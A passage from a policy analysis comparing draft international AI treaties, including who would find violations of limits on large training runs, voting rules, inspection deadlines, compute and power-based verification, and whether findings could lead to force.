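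The draft does not bar an accused member from voting. That member's vote would rarely decide the outcome, but its absence might, since any six members could prevent a vote by staying away. The five permanent members would need at least one elected member to join them to do this. Eight elected members voting together could find the United States or China in violation even if every permanent member objected, which neither government is likely to welcome.

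The draft also leaves unclear whether only the Council can make a finding. Under Article IV, the agency must keep information about a declared training run confidential unless it "determines that the declared training violates the Treaty". It must then give all the parties enough information to determine for themselves whether a violation occurred. So the agency's staff, the Council and each government might all make their own finding. The conference may "consider" compliance matters that the Council reports, but the draft doesn't give it the power to overturn a finding. Negotiators could fill most of these gaps with a few sentences. The drafters write that they aren't well versed in international law and offer the text as an illustration.

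In State A's case, the most useful provision may be Article VII, which applies without any finding of a violation. If the agency judges that it cannot get enough assurance about how a site is using its chips, the site must switch them off, and inspectors or other approved methods must confirm that they stay off. The test resembles the IAEA's "not able to verify" rule, but it leads to an immediate shutdown instead of a report to the Security Council. State A could dispute the order under Article XI, but nothing in the text would suspend the order during the dispute. An innocent operator could lose weeks of work, so a final treaty would probably need a quick review process.

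### A council of the United States and China

Scher and colleagues would replace the 15-seat Council with one that starts with two members, the United States and China. Their draft has no conference of the parties, apart from a review meeting every three years. A technical body under a Director-General would coordinate monitoring. They argue that decision-making power should reflect geopolitical realities, and that a small council can respond faster.

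Article III requires consensus for all "proactive" decisions by the Council. "Proactive" is not among the 20 terms the draft defines, and the next sentence refers to "proposed changes", which fits a new rule better than a judgement about past conduct. But according to MIRI's summary, the Council performs its governance functions by unanimous consensus, and these probably include findings of violations.

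While the Council has only two members, majority voting and consensus have the same effect. A majority of two is two, so neither the United States nor China could be found in formal violation unless it agreed. The choice would matter if the Council admitted a third member. Majority voting would then let two members rule against the other, while consensus would preserve both existing vetoes and give each new member its own, making formal findings of violation harder to reach.

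Council members can veto more than the finding of a violation. The Council must agree unanimously to a challenge inspection, including one on either member's territory. Each member may also veto the technical body's decisions, apparently including an order to pause a training run. The Director-General can tighten the limits for 30 days in an emergency, but the Council must approve any extension.

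The draft partly makes up for this by requiring permission in advance. A run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP cannot start until American and Chinese inspectors at the site have both approved it in writing. Either country could therefore stop the other's declared run without proving anything. This is a much stronger power than the right to propose a finding that the other side can block, but it only works on runs that a state declares.

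Other countries would be in a weaker position. If a country had no seat on the Council, the United States and China could find it in violation without giving it a vote, but either of them could also block the finding to protect it. The Council may invite other parties of its choosing to join its discussions and see sensitive information.

The consensus rule protects the Director-General from pressure by one government. If a recall counts as a proactive decision, both governments would have to agree to it. In the book's draft, a recall would require the votes of two-thirds of the Council. Either way, the United States would need support from other governments to remove a Director-General, as it needed when the OPCW dismissed José Bustani in 2002.

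### Separate verification, and force on "credible evidence"

The two-member Council would probably deadlock if one member made a serious accusation against the other, so Scher and colleagues let each member reach its own conclusion. Under Article X, the United States and China run independent verification programmes based on their intelligence services. The technical body must give both countries all the information it receives or generates that is relevant to compliance, without filtering it.

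This resembles the old treaties between Washington and Moscow but adds a shared body of evidence. China could not easily dismiss an American accusation as guesswork if its own analysts had the same records of power and network use. Other parties have no comparable right to the information.

Unfiltered sharing could also endanger sources. The same article provides for whistleblower protection and lets the technical body disclose whistleblowers' identities only when strictly necessary. But if an engineer at an American laboratory reported a secret training run, the US government would normally receive everything in the report that concerned compliance, which might be enough to identify the engineer. Similarly, if a US ally submitted intelligence about China, China would receive it too. The agreement would need an exception for sources, even if that weakened the guarantee of equal access.

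Both drafts let a government act without a finding. Under Article XII, any party may take "protective actions" if there is "credible evidence" that a state or another actor is working towards superintelligence in breach of the agreement, or is about to. These actions can include cyberattacks, seizure of chips and military strikes on data centres. They must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort. Outside emergencies, the party must first try other measures, such as sanctions or an appeal to the UN Security Council.

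Neither draft defines "credible evidence", and the state that wants to act would decide whether it had any. Article II lowers the bar further by presuming that any unauthorised development that breaks the training limits aims at superintelligence. If State B had credible evidence that State A had gone slightly over 10^24 FLOP, it could therefore claim that this condition was met without showing what State A intended to build.

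A state that acts must publish a statement of its purpose, the facilities it targeted and the conditions under which it will stop, and must commit to stopping once those conditions are met. The Council examines afterwards whether the action complied with the article. If it finds that the action was unnecessary, disproportionate or badly targeted, it can use the same measures against that state as against any other violator, from extra monitoring to a call for sanctions. The article doesn't list weak evidence as a separate ground for censure, but the Council could presumably consider it, because an action without credible evidence would not comply.

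Under the book's draft, a majority of the 15 members could condemn the state that acted, and the Council would report its review to the conference. Under MIRI's draft, the United States or China could block criticism of its own action. Parties also promise not to retaliate against protective actions that meet the requirements. If China disabled an American data centre and the two countries disagreed about whether the action met the requirements, the Council could not settle the dispute.

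Scher and colleagues defend the article by arguing that governments will act against a grave threat anyway, and that explicit conditions may deter violations and limit abuse. This is a reasonable argument for requiring a public statement and a clear end point, but a weaker one for the evidence standard. The draft requires more agreement before a finding than before a military strike, even though a wrongful strike does more harm than a wrongful finding.

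The legal basis is also open to dispute. Article XII cites Article 51 of the UN Charter, which preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Lawyers disagree about how far this covers an attack that has not started, and training a model would be a difficult case even for those who read it broadly. Scher and colleagues also cite Chapter VII of the Charter, which gives the Security Council, not individual governments, the power to authorise force.

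Under the book's draft, a party that wants to leave the agreement must give 12 months' notice and hand over or disable its large chip clusters under the agency's supervision. It remains subject to protective actions after it leaves. MIRI's summary describes a similar process. These rules respond to the threat of withdrawal that North Korea and Iran have used against the IAEA, though a state that had decided to break the main limits might ignore them too.

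### The deadlines

Both drafts use the same timetable for an accusation. The right-hand column shows how much computation State A's site could do in that time, as a multiple of the 10^24 FLOP limit.

| Step | Deadline | Computation at State A's site |
|---|---|---|
| Accused state acknowledges the concern | 36 hours | 0.5 times the limit |
| Accused state explains itself | 5 days from the notification | 1.7 times |
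| Council decides whether to inspect | None | – |
| State gives access once the Council calls an inspection | 24 hours | 0.3 times |
| Inspectors report | None | – |
| Council decides whether there was a violation | None | – |

If the Council approved an inspection as soon as the five days ended, inspectors could reach the site on the sixth day. By then State A could have done about twice the permitted computation. A party may also request a challenge inspection immediately under Article X, and the wait could then be as short as 24 hours after the vote. During the wait, other governments may watch the site and search people and vehicles that leave it, but these searches would not stop someone from sending a trained model over a network.

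Scher and colleagues hope the timetable is fast enough that governments will wait for a ruling before taking protective actions. But the deadlines apply only to the accused state, so the Council could take months to rule, as the IAEA's Board did over Iran.

Choosing inspectors could cause another delay, because both the state that asked for the inspection and the state under suspicion must approve the team. The drafts provide for lists of approved inspectors, which would prevent this delay if the parties agreed on the lists in advance. Each country would face no more than 20 challenge inspections a year unless the Council changed the limit.

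### How the MIRI draft uses its precedents

The notes to MIRI's draft cite a precedent for almost every article, and some of these citations are accurate. The Chemical Weapons Convention does give a state ten days to answer a question about its compliance. The draft shortens this to five days because AI develops quickly. Article XIV of the Convention also lets the OPCW's Council help settle disputes, much as the notes describe.

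Article XII of the Convention gives the Conference of all the parties the tasks of recommending remedies, including sanctions, and bringing cases to the UN. Scher and colleagues wrongly assign these tasks to the OPCW's Executive Council. The Council can make recommendations to the Conference, and a separate provision in Article VIII lets it go to the UN directly if a case is both grave and urgent.

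MIRI's draft gives the whole response to two governments. Article XII of the Convention is not a precedent for that, because the Convention divides the response between its Council and its Conference.

MIRI's draft also cites the Convention's challenge inspections as its model but reverses the default. An OPCW inspection goes ahead unless the Council votes to stop it, a rule meant to prevent an accused state from blocking inspectors. MIRI's draft would allow an inspection only if every member of its own Council agreed, so the United States or China could block one.

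Finally, the notes describe the two-member Council as an emulation of "the NPT's Board of Governors". That board belongs to the IAEA, and no member can veto the board's findings. The joint commissions of the Cold War treaties, which the notes also mention, are a much closer match. These errors don't make the design unworkable, but a negotiator should not assume that existing treaties have tested it.

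### Automatic alarms and other proposals

Andersson Sundén and colleagues focus on how a case begins, in a proposal they developed at a two-day research event in April 2026. It would combine an organisation like the OPCW with a monitoring network like the test-ban treaty's. The network would collect data on electricity use, chip exports and cloud computing, along with information that operators volunteer. An unusual pattern of computation would automatically trigger an inspection.

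This would spare governments from having to accuse a state with a powerful ally. The proposal does not name a body to rule on the inspectors' findings, and it leaves open how sensitive the triggers should be.

The trigger's sensitivity would greatly affect how many innocent sites were inspected. In the earlier example of 1,000 sites, about 50 of the 59 inspections would be at innocent sites. If the false alarm rate fell from 5% to 1% and the sensors still caught 90% of violators, there would be about 19 inspections, and roughly half would find a violator. In practice, a less sensitive trigger would probably also miss more violations. Whoever set the trigger would therefore have some of the power that a council has when it votes on an inspection.

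An alarm also cannot make the hardest judgements. Andersson Sundén and colleagues point out that chemical inspectors can check whether a banned substance is present, whereas AI inspectors may have to judge whether a capability is dangerous. A limit on computation avoids some of this difficulty, but somebody would still have to interpret the limit.

Other proposals start from the nuclear model. In 2023 Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, then leaders of OpenAI, wrote in *Governance of superintelligence* that the world would probably need something like an IAEA for the most advanced AI. They listed inspections, audits and tests of compliance but did not specify who would rule on violations. Copying the IAEA's rules in full would give that power to a board of governments.

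*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes that an international organisation certify countries whose regulation of AI meets agreed standards. Other countries could refuse to import products made with AI from an uncertified country, and could stop selling that country specialised chips. A refusal to certify would in effect be a finding of violation, but each country would have to show that it complied. The proposal covers civilian AI, so it would not apply to a secret military project.

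An agreement could also require less. The US–China agreement described in War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* would require large runs to be declared in advance and monitored, but would not limit their size. Whoever judged compliance would only have to determine whether any large run went undeclared or unmonitored. *Proving the Negative* calls this a weaker bargain than a cap and warns that some uncertainty would remain, which domestic opponents could use to demand ever more assurance.

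In *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, Martin and Kelly (2026) argue that mutual restraint is the rational choice for both the United States and China. In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (2026), they argue that limits on how companies develop and deploy frontier AI can be verified, reported on and independently audited. Independent auditors could supply evidence that both governments trust. A treaty would still have to state whether the auditors' conclusion is a finding or only evidence for another body to judge.

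### The main designs compared

The table includes a direct copy of the IAEA for comparison.

| Design | Who finds a violation | Members | Votes needed | Can the accused vote? | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| If Anyone Builds It | Executive Council | 15 governments, five with permanent seats | A majority, with at least ten members taking part | Yes, if it has a seat | More monitoring, surrender of chips, a call for sanctions, or a recommendation to take protective actions |
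| Scher and colleagues | Executive Council | The United States and China at first | Both | Yes, if it has a seat, and it can block the finding | The same measures, though parties may take protective actions without a finding |
| Andersson Sundén and colleagues | Not specified | Not specified | None to start an inspection after an alarm | Not specified | Inspectors visit the site |
| Copy of the IAEA | Board of Governors | 35 governments | A majority of those voting | Yes, if it has a seat | Report to all members, the Security Council and the General Assembly |

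## Whether an AI agreement needs a standing board with power to find violations

The case for a standing board with direct findings power depends on five premises:

1. Speed: a violation could do its damage before governments had time to convene and argue about it.
2. Evidence: inspectors could usually establish enough for a board to rule on.
3. Credibility: governments would believe the board more than they believe each other.
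4. Effect: a finding would change what the violator does, or what other governments do about it.
5. Consent: the United States and China would accept a board that could rule against them.

Speed is the main reason to make the board permanent. The other premises are about whether the board would work. If one of them is only partly true, an agreement might still use one, but with narrower powers.

### Speed: could a ruling come in time?

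At the 40% utilisation assumed in the table, State A's 10,000 chips could reach 10^24 FLOP in 2.9 days. Both draft treaties give an accused state five days to explain itself, so the run could finish before the explanation was due. A higher limit or a smaller site would lengthen the run, possibly well beyond five days.

| Chips at the site | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^25 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP |
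|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 H100s | 29 days | 293 days | 8 years |
| 10,000 H100s | 2.9 days | 29 days | 293 days |
| 100,000 H100s | 7 hours | 2.9 days | 29 days |

If the limit were 10^26 FLOP and inspectors noticed the run early, even a board that met every three months could rule on State A's site before the run crossed the limit. At a site with 100,000 chips, the board would have a month to rule. So the speed premise is strongest for a low limit or a very large site.

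It also matters whether anyone can undo a violation. If a training run exceeds the limit, inspectors can seal the resulting model or watch the operator delete it, provided it is still in the building. But a model with 70 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes, which someone could copy out in about 45 seconds over a connection of 25 gigabits a second. No board could act that fast, so protection has to come from technical limits on what leaves the site. Nuclear inspectors have more time. The IAEA aims to detect the loss of a bomb's worth of separated plutonium within about a month, and the state would still have to build the weapon.

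A critic could argue that the speed premise also counts against a standing board, because a board would be too late to stop a violation that takes three days. On this view, the agreement needs automatic controls instead of better judges. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) describes one such control, a licensing system under which chips need permission before they can run a job, so enforcement would come before the computation.

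Even with automatic controls, someone still has to make decisions. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors could, in extreme cases, demand that a state turn off its chips during an investigation, but they warn that this could be expensive. At $2 an hour for each H100, a rate they use in one of their cost estimates, State A's site would lose about $480,000 a day in computing time, or $10 million over three weeks, not counting lost customers. If the pause was a mistake, the operator needs someone who can lift it quickly. A standing board could meet within days, which would be hard for a conference of all the parties.

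The need to act quickly is therefore a good reason to let inspectors order a short pause and have a permanent board review it. It is a weaker reason to rush the final ruling, because the board can take a few weeks once the chips are idle and the model cannot be moved.

### Evidence: what could inspectors measure?

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) concludes that governments could start inspecting data centres immediately if they allowed access. Inspectors would count the chips and install cameras to make sure that nobody removed any. It would be much harder to show that nobody had used the chips for a large training run.

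One method is compute accounting, in which the operator shows how it used enough of its chip-hours that the rest would be too few for a violation. State A's site had 10,000 chips running for 504 hours, or 5.04 million chip-hours. A run of 10^24 FLOP would need about 702,000 of them at 40% utilisation, or 14% of the total. State A would therefore have to account for more than 86% of its chip-hours to show that it could not have broken the main limit, and more than 99.8% to show that it could not have passed the drafts' reporting threshold of 10^22 FLOP.

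Inspectors also need to check the operator's records. They could re-run part of the declared work on a computer that both sides trust, but Scher and Thiergart say such a facility would be very hard to build.

Electricity use is a rougher measure of computation. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts continuously. Over 70 hours it would use roughly 700 megawatt-hours. That is consistent with a run of 10^24 FLOP at 40% utilisation, but also with half as much computation at 20% utilisation if the chips drew the same power. A meter reading alone therefore cannot establish whether the site exceeded the limit.

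A steady load also doesn't prove that the chips were training anything. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that climate models and molecular simulations can look similar to training, and that no published study gives a false alarm rate for detecting training from power use. The Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust* (September 2026), however, cites early results suggesting that patterns of electricity use can help tell training from other work. State A says it was running simulations, which is hard to rule out with a power meter.

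The table gives a rough summary of what these studies suggest about each question a board might ask.

| Question | How inspectors could answer it | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| How many chips are at a declared site? | Count them and install cameras | High, if the state gives access |
| How much computation did they do? | Power meters and chip records | Rough |
| Were they training a model? | Network taps, or re-running part of the declared work | Needs years of development to withstand a determined state |
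| Does the state have hidden sites? | Chip sales records, intelligence and whistleblowers | Uncertain |
| Is a model or a line of research dangerous? | Tests and expert review | Low, and partly a matter of judgement |

Harack and colleagues broadly agree. They judge that governments could not verify rules on data-centre computing today but probably could after five years of serious effort. Their estimate is somewhat more credible because they assume difficult conditions, including rapid improvements in algorithms and training spread across many small sites. Baker and colleagues are also cautiously optimistic about the long run. They note that whistleblower programmes and staff interviews need little preparation, though nobody knows how well they would work against a state that chose staff for their loyalty.

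AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) is more confident, arguing that inspectors inside data centres, with access to hardware and staff, could make it extremely difficult to hide an unapproved training run. This is plausible for known sites but less so for secret ones. A 2023 estimate put the number of data centres using more than 10 megawatts at between 335 and 1,325 worldwide, which *How to Catch a GPU* considers probably too low. A smaller site could draw about as much power as a large hospital or a cold-storage warehouse, and the traffic that distinguishes training stays on the internal network, where outside eavesdroppers can't see it.

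Harack and colleagues give the example of perfect monitoring that covers only 80% of a country's hardware. If that country had a million H100-equivalents, the 200,000 unmonitored ones could perform 10^24 FLOP in about three and a half hours. A board might rule accurately on every case it received and still miss the most important violation if it took place on unmonitored hardware.

Negotiators could also simplify the evidence by restricting what a site can do. Scher and Thiergart describe dividing chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones outside. The slow connections could carry text to users but not the data that chips exchange during training. A group working alone would need about 229 days to reach 10^24 FLOP. State A had declared that its site served existing models, so if that was true, it could have accepted this restriction with little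 disruption. Inspectors would mainly have had to check the cables.

### Who decides what counts as dangerous?

No instrument can measure whether research is dangerous. Scher and colleagues define artificial superintelligence as AI so capable that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, a capability nobody can safely test. Their draft restricts research that advances AI towards that point but allows narrower work such as medical diagnostics. A method that makes a medical model train more efficiently might do the same for a general one, so even honest experts could disagree about whether the draft allows it. An international division with a representative from each party would interpret the boundary and could propose changes to it.

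An AI agreement may not need a board to judge violations that are easy to measure. But when a violation depends on what people consider dangerous, the board's members may simply disagree as their governments do.

Most of State A's case falls between these extremes. Meters and logs could show how much training took place, but somebody still has to decide whether eight related runs count as one and whether a refusal to open the logs was reasonable. A board could answer these ordinary legal questions consistently. For research and capabilities, the parties could replace the judgement with a rule agreed beforehand, such as a list of banned methods or a maximum score on a particular test. The board would then decide only whether the state broke the rule. Baker and colleagues point out that governments would still need separate work to find out whether such a rule addresses the danger. Scher and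 Thiergart also warn that the science of testing models is at an early stage, so a board that ruled on test scores might make precise findings that don't reflect the danger.

The evidence premise therefore supports a board with power to find violations of technical rules at known sites. It gives much less support to a board that could declare a model or a research programme dangerous on its own judgement.

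### Credibility: would anyone believe the board?

A common body is better placed to persuade other states of a violation than a single accusing state is. NATO's members, though allies of the United States, took more than four years to fully endorse the American finding on the 9M729 missile, and a rival would be harder to persuade.

The board's membership affects how much others trust it. The Lowy Institute warns that a verifier with its own leading AI companies might go easy on them or use inspections to spy on competitors. It suggests that Australia, which has no such companies, could help with verification, but acknowledges that Beijing would be unlikely to see a US ally as neutral.

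Secrecy is a harder problem because the most convincing evidence may be something nobody wants to show the board. If State B learned about a hidden training run from an intercepted call, it could lose the source by revealing the recording. If the proof was in State A's training code, showing the code could give away a valuable method.

To protect trade secrets, Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data centre whose hardware, staff and security both sides check. Software would examine the code and data without showing them to either side. If it couldn't settle the matter, human assessors could look at agreed parts of the material and pass on only a yes or no answer to each question. The assessors might then have to accept restrictions, such as not working for any government or major AI company for several years. The most extreme restriction would be living in isolation for years, which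 Harack and colleagues consider unworkable in most cases.

Other governments can't check the reasoning behind a bare "yes" or "no". The parties could reduce the chance of a mistake by using three teams of assessors. If each team was wrong 10% of the time and their errors were independent, a majority of them would be wrong in about 2.8% of cases. The errors probably wouldn't be independent, because all three teams would use the same tools and see the same records. Still, a rival that had approved the building, the software and the assessors in advance would find it harder to dismiss the answer than an accusation based on secret intelligence.

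War on the Rocks argues that even narrow, harmless-looking reports could expose a laboratory's schedule when combined with each other and with satellite images and hiring records, and that better AI might later extract more from the same data. It recommends letting the inspected state verify what inspectors collected, kept and disclosed, but says that whether this would work against a determined government is conjecture.

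Intelligence is easier to use as a lead than as evidence. State B could tell the inspectors where to look, and the board could rule on what they found there. The IAEA used American satellite images of North Korea in a similar way in 1993. The method works for buildings and chips, but it is less useful if the only evidence is a conversation between two researchers, because inspectors may have nothing to visit.

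### Effect: would a finding change anything?

In 1961 Fred Iklé, an American strategist then at the RAND Corporation, published *After Detection – What?* He thought the debate on arms control focused too much on catching violators and too little on what would happen next. In his view, the risk of discovery deters a government only if it expects to lose more from the other side's response than it would gain from the violation.

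A simple formula shows why this matters for a board. Let D be the chance that inspectors detect a violation, F the chance that the board then makes a finding, R the chance that governments respond to the finding, L the violator's loss from a response, and G its gain from cheating. A government that weighs gains against losses is deterred only when D × F × R × L is greater than G. The percentages below are illustrative, and the calculation assumes that governments respond only after a finding.

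| | D | F | R | Chance of a response | Loss needed to deter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 90% | 80% | 30% | 21.6% | 4.6 times the gain |
| Perfect detection | 100% | 80% | 30% | 24% | 4.2 times |
| Board always makes a finding | 90% | 100% | 30% | 27% | 3.7 times |
| Response twice as likely | 90% | 80% | 60% | 43.2% | 2.3 times |

In this example, doubling the chance of a response helps far more than perfecting the inspectors or the board. A board could still make a response more likely, because a finding gives hesitant governments a reason to act and helps them act together.

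Scholars disagree about how harsh the response to a treaty violation needs to be. In *On Compliance* (1993), Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued that governments usually intend to keep their promises, and that many violations result from unclear rules, a lack of administrative capacity or the time it takes to adjust. They recommended clarifying the rules and offering practical help, and thought formal sanctions were costly and seldom useful. Their view became known as the managerial school.

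George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996) that compliance often looks good because treaties require governments to do little more than they would have done anyway. They argued that the more a treaty requires governments to give up, the more they gain by cheating and the stronger the punishment has to be to deter them. Their view is known as the enforcement school.

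Each school fits some of the cases. Greece had a badly organised emissions office, fixed it after an adverse ruling and recovered its trading rights, much as Chayes and Chayes would expect. Syria under Assad hid chemical weapons and kept hiding them after the OPCW set a deadline and took away Syria's vote. A ban on large training runs would ask governments and companies to give up something they badly want, so the enforcement school probably gives better guidance on deliberate violations of the main limit. The managerial approach suits late reports and errors in a chip register, which would probably be far more common.

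The possible responses to a deliberate violation depend on who committed it. A country that imports its AI chips could lose its supply, which is a serious threat because only a few major suppliers would have to cooperate. If the United States or China violated the agreement, the other's main threat would be to resume its own training. That threat could deter both, but carrying it out would restart the race the agreement was meant to stop. A government might therefore overlook a modest violation to save the rest of the agreement.

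War on the Rocks recommends that the parties agree beforehand on what counts as a significant breach and what the consequences will be. Smaller consequences would also be easier to carry out. Baker and colleagues suggest partial penalties for ambiguous cases, so that a state can't build up a large violation from many doubtful ones. For instance, if State A lost access to new chips for three months after withholding its logs, nobody would have to choose between ignoring the refusal and ending the agreement.

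### Consent: would the United States and China accept it?

The United States and China have both rejected important international rulings against them. In 1986 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had broken international law by supporting rebels in Nicaragua and mining its harbours. The United States had already stopped taking part in the case, and it later vetoed a Security Council resolution calling for compliance. In 2016 a tribunal rejected most of China's claims in the South China Sea, and China refused to recognise the ruling.

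A country can also join a treaty but make exceptions for itself. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives parties no right to refuse a challenge inspection, but the American law that implements it lets the president refuse one that may threaten national security. An AI agreement might lose much of its force in the same way, even if both countries sign it.

Trade disputes do provide some evidence that powerful countries will comply with rulings against them. The United States lifted tariffs on steel in 2003 after losing a case at the World Trade Organization, and China dropped its export quotas on rare earths after losing one in 2014. Each country could also bring cases of its own, so it had a reason to keep the system working. But both disputes were commercial. In 2022, when trade panels ruled against American metal tariffs that the government had justified on security grounds, the United States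 refused to let the organisation judge its security. Governments would almost certainly treat advanced AI as a security matter too.

A deeper obstacle, according to War on the Rocks, is that if a lead in AI might bring a lasting advantage, the country in front has little reason to let anyone slow it down or watch it. A board would be easier to accept if neither side could be sure its lead would last.

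Official talks have so far been much less ambitious. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026) describes a planned dialogue on AI that came out of the May 2026 summit between Presidents Trump and Xi. It predicts that disagreements over access, verification and relative advantage will make the discussions fragile. Researchers have gone further. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, a joint study published in November 2026 by American, Chinese and other researchers (Shih, Song and colleagues), compares verification through human oversight, technical proofs and computing infrastructure. They caution that the methods vary in maturity and need more testing. Their cooperation suggests that specialists from the two countries can discuss the same technical problems, but it doesn't commit either government to a board.

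Each government might be more willing to accept findings on narrow questions. A ruling that State A missed a deadline to open its logs is less threatening than one that it has a secret programme to dominate the world with AI. The board could also officially clear a government of a false accusation, which no one could do for Ukraine and the United States in 2022. Still, consent is the weakest of the five premises, because neither country has shown that it would let other governments make a final ruling on a major military programme.

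### Could a finding lead to war?

A finding can give a government an excuse to use force, as the Security Council's statement on Iraq did in 2003 and the IAEA Board's finding on Iran may have done in 2025. In both cases governments attacked without authorisation from the body that had judged compliance. Neither case proves that a finding caused a war, and governments may go to war even without a final ruling, as they did in Iraq.

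Inspections can add to the danger. War on the Rocks cites Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman's argument that arms control is so rare because the access needed to check a rival can also reveal weaknesses to exploit in a war. An AI inspectorate would have a list of the largest data centres and know which ones mattered most. Harack and colleagues suggest a partial solution, which they call highly speculative. States could keep the computers that run military models in sealed shipping containers, so that inspectors could monitor the computing without knowing where it was. Training would stay in large, known buildings. An attack on those buildings could set back a country's AI development without disabling its armed forces, making a surprise attack less attractive.

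A board may also reduce the risk that a government will use force against a suspected violator. Without a board, the suspicious government has only its own analysts to consult, and the accused government has no forum in which to prove its innocence. A credible procedure gives the suspicious government a reason to wait, particularly if the chips involved have already been shut off. The board's ruling can also distinguish a paperwork failure from a dangerous training run.

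Much depends on what the treaty lets a finding authorise. Scher and colleagues would let their Council answer a finding by recommending "Protective Actions", which include military strikes. An accused government would have to treat every hearing as a possible step towards an attack, and might expel the inspectors before the vote. A treaty could instead state that a finding does not authorise force and that only the Security Council can. This would weaken deterrence somewhat, but a government determined to attack could still claim self-defence, as it can now. Board members would also find it easier to rule on small violations if they knew their ruling could not authorise an attack.

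### Four designs for State A

The comparison below starts on the day the inspectors submit their report on State A's 10,000 chips. The times are illustrative, based on the assumptions that meetings take place promptly and that the site keeps running until somebody makes a decision.

- Under referral only, the parties discuss the case and can pass it to the Security Council. The estimate uses the 168 days that Cuba's complaint took.
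- Under split power, a challenge inspection takes 38.5 days at the Chemical Weapons Convention's longest time limits, and the council meets a week later.
- A board of states gives State A two weeks to reply and holds a special session a week after that.
- Under the last design, a technical panel fixes the facts before a council rules. State A has five days to reply, the panel has nine days to finish its work, and the council has a week to decide. The council has 15 members and needs a majority of those entitled to vote. State A is a member but may not vote, and its seat does not count towards the total.

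| Design | Days to a decision | Further computation by then | Who can block a finding | Most likely error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Referral only | 168, possibly with no ruling | 57 times the limit | State A at the meeting, or a permanent member in the Security Council | Missing a violation |
| Split power | About 46 | 16 times | 14 of the council's 41 members, by withholding support | Missing a violation |
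| Board of states | 21, or up to 90 if it waits for a regular meeting | 7 to 31 times | As many votes against as in favour, or 12 of 35 members staying away | Delay, or leniency towards a friend |
| Panel, then council | 21 | 7 times | Seven of the 14 voting members, by withholding support | Adopting a technical mistake by the panel |

A pause would affect the amount of computation more than the choice of design does. If inspectors could turn the chips off after two days, State A's further computation would be only about 0.7 times the limit, however long the ruling took. Negotiators could add that power to any of the four designs.

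The panel would begin with three factual questions: whether the site could have exceeded the limit, whether any program adjusted a model's parameters (the drafts' definition of training), and whether State A refused a secure way to examine the logs. On the evidence so far, the site had the capacity and State A refused access, but the panel can't tell whether the chips were training anything. It would have to report all three answers, including its uncertainty about training.

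The council could then find State A in violation for making a false declaration and withholding the logs, leave the main charge undecided, and keep the chips off until inspectors had seen the records. If State A was innocent, it could restart the site by showing inspectors the logs, but if it was guilty, it would have to reveal the training run or leave 10,000 chips idle.

The council should not be able to change the panel's factual findings, or its members could vote to remove an inconvenient measurement. It could send the report back to the panel once if it found a gap. These limits protect the evidence from politics but give the panel a lot of influence. State A would therefore need a chance to challenge the calculations before the panel finished them, and the panel should publish any disagreement among its members.

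Several treaties already use parts of this arrangement. The Kyoto Protocol's expert reviewers examined a country's accounts before the enforcement branch ruled. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, neither the accuser nor the accused takes part when the OPCW's Council decides whether to stop a challenge inspection. No arms-control treaty has combined a vote that excludes the accused with a fact-finding panel whose conclusions bind the council, so the 21-day estimate is the least tested of the four.

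The design also needs a council with more than two members. If the United States and China were the only members, excluding the accused would leave its rival as the sole judge. Even with 15 members, State A's allies and opponents could still vote for political reasons. And if State A had trained the model at a site it never declared, the panel would have no records to examine until someone found the site.
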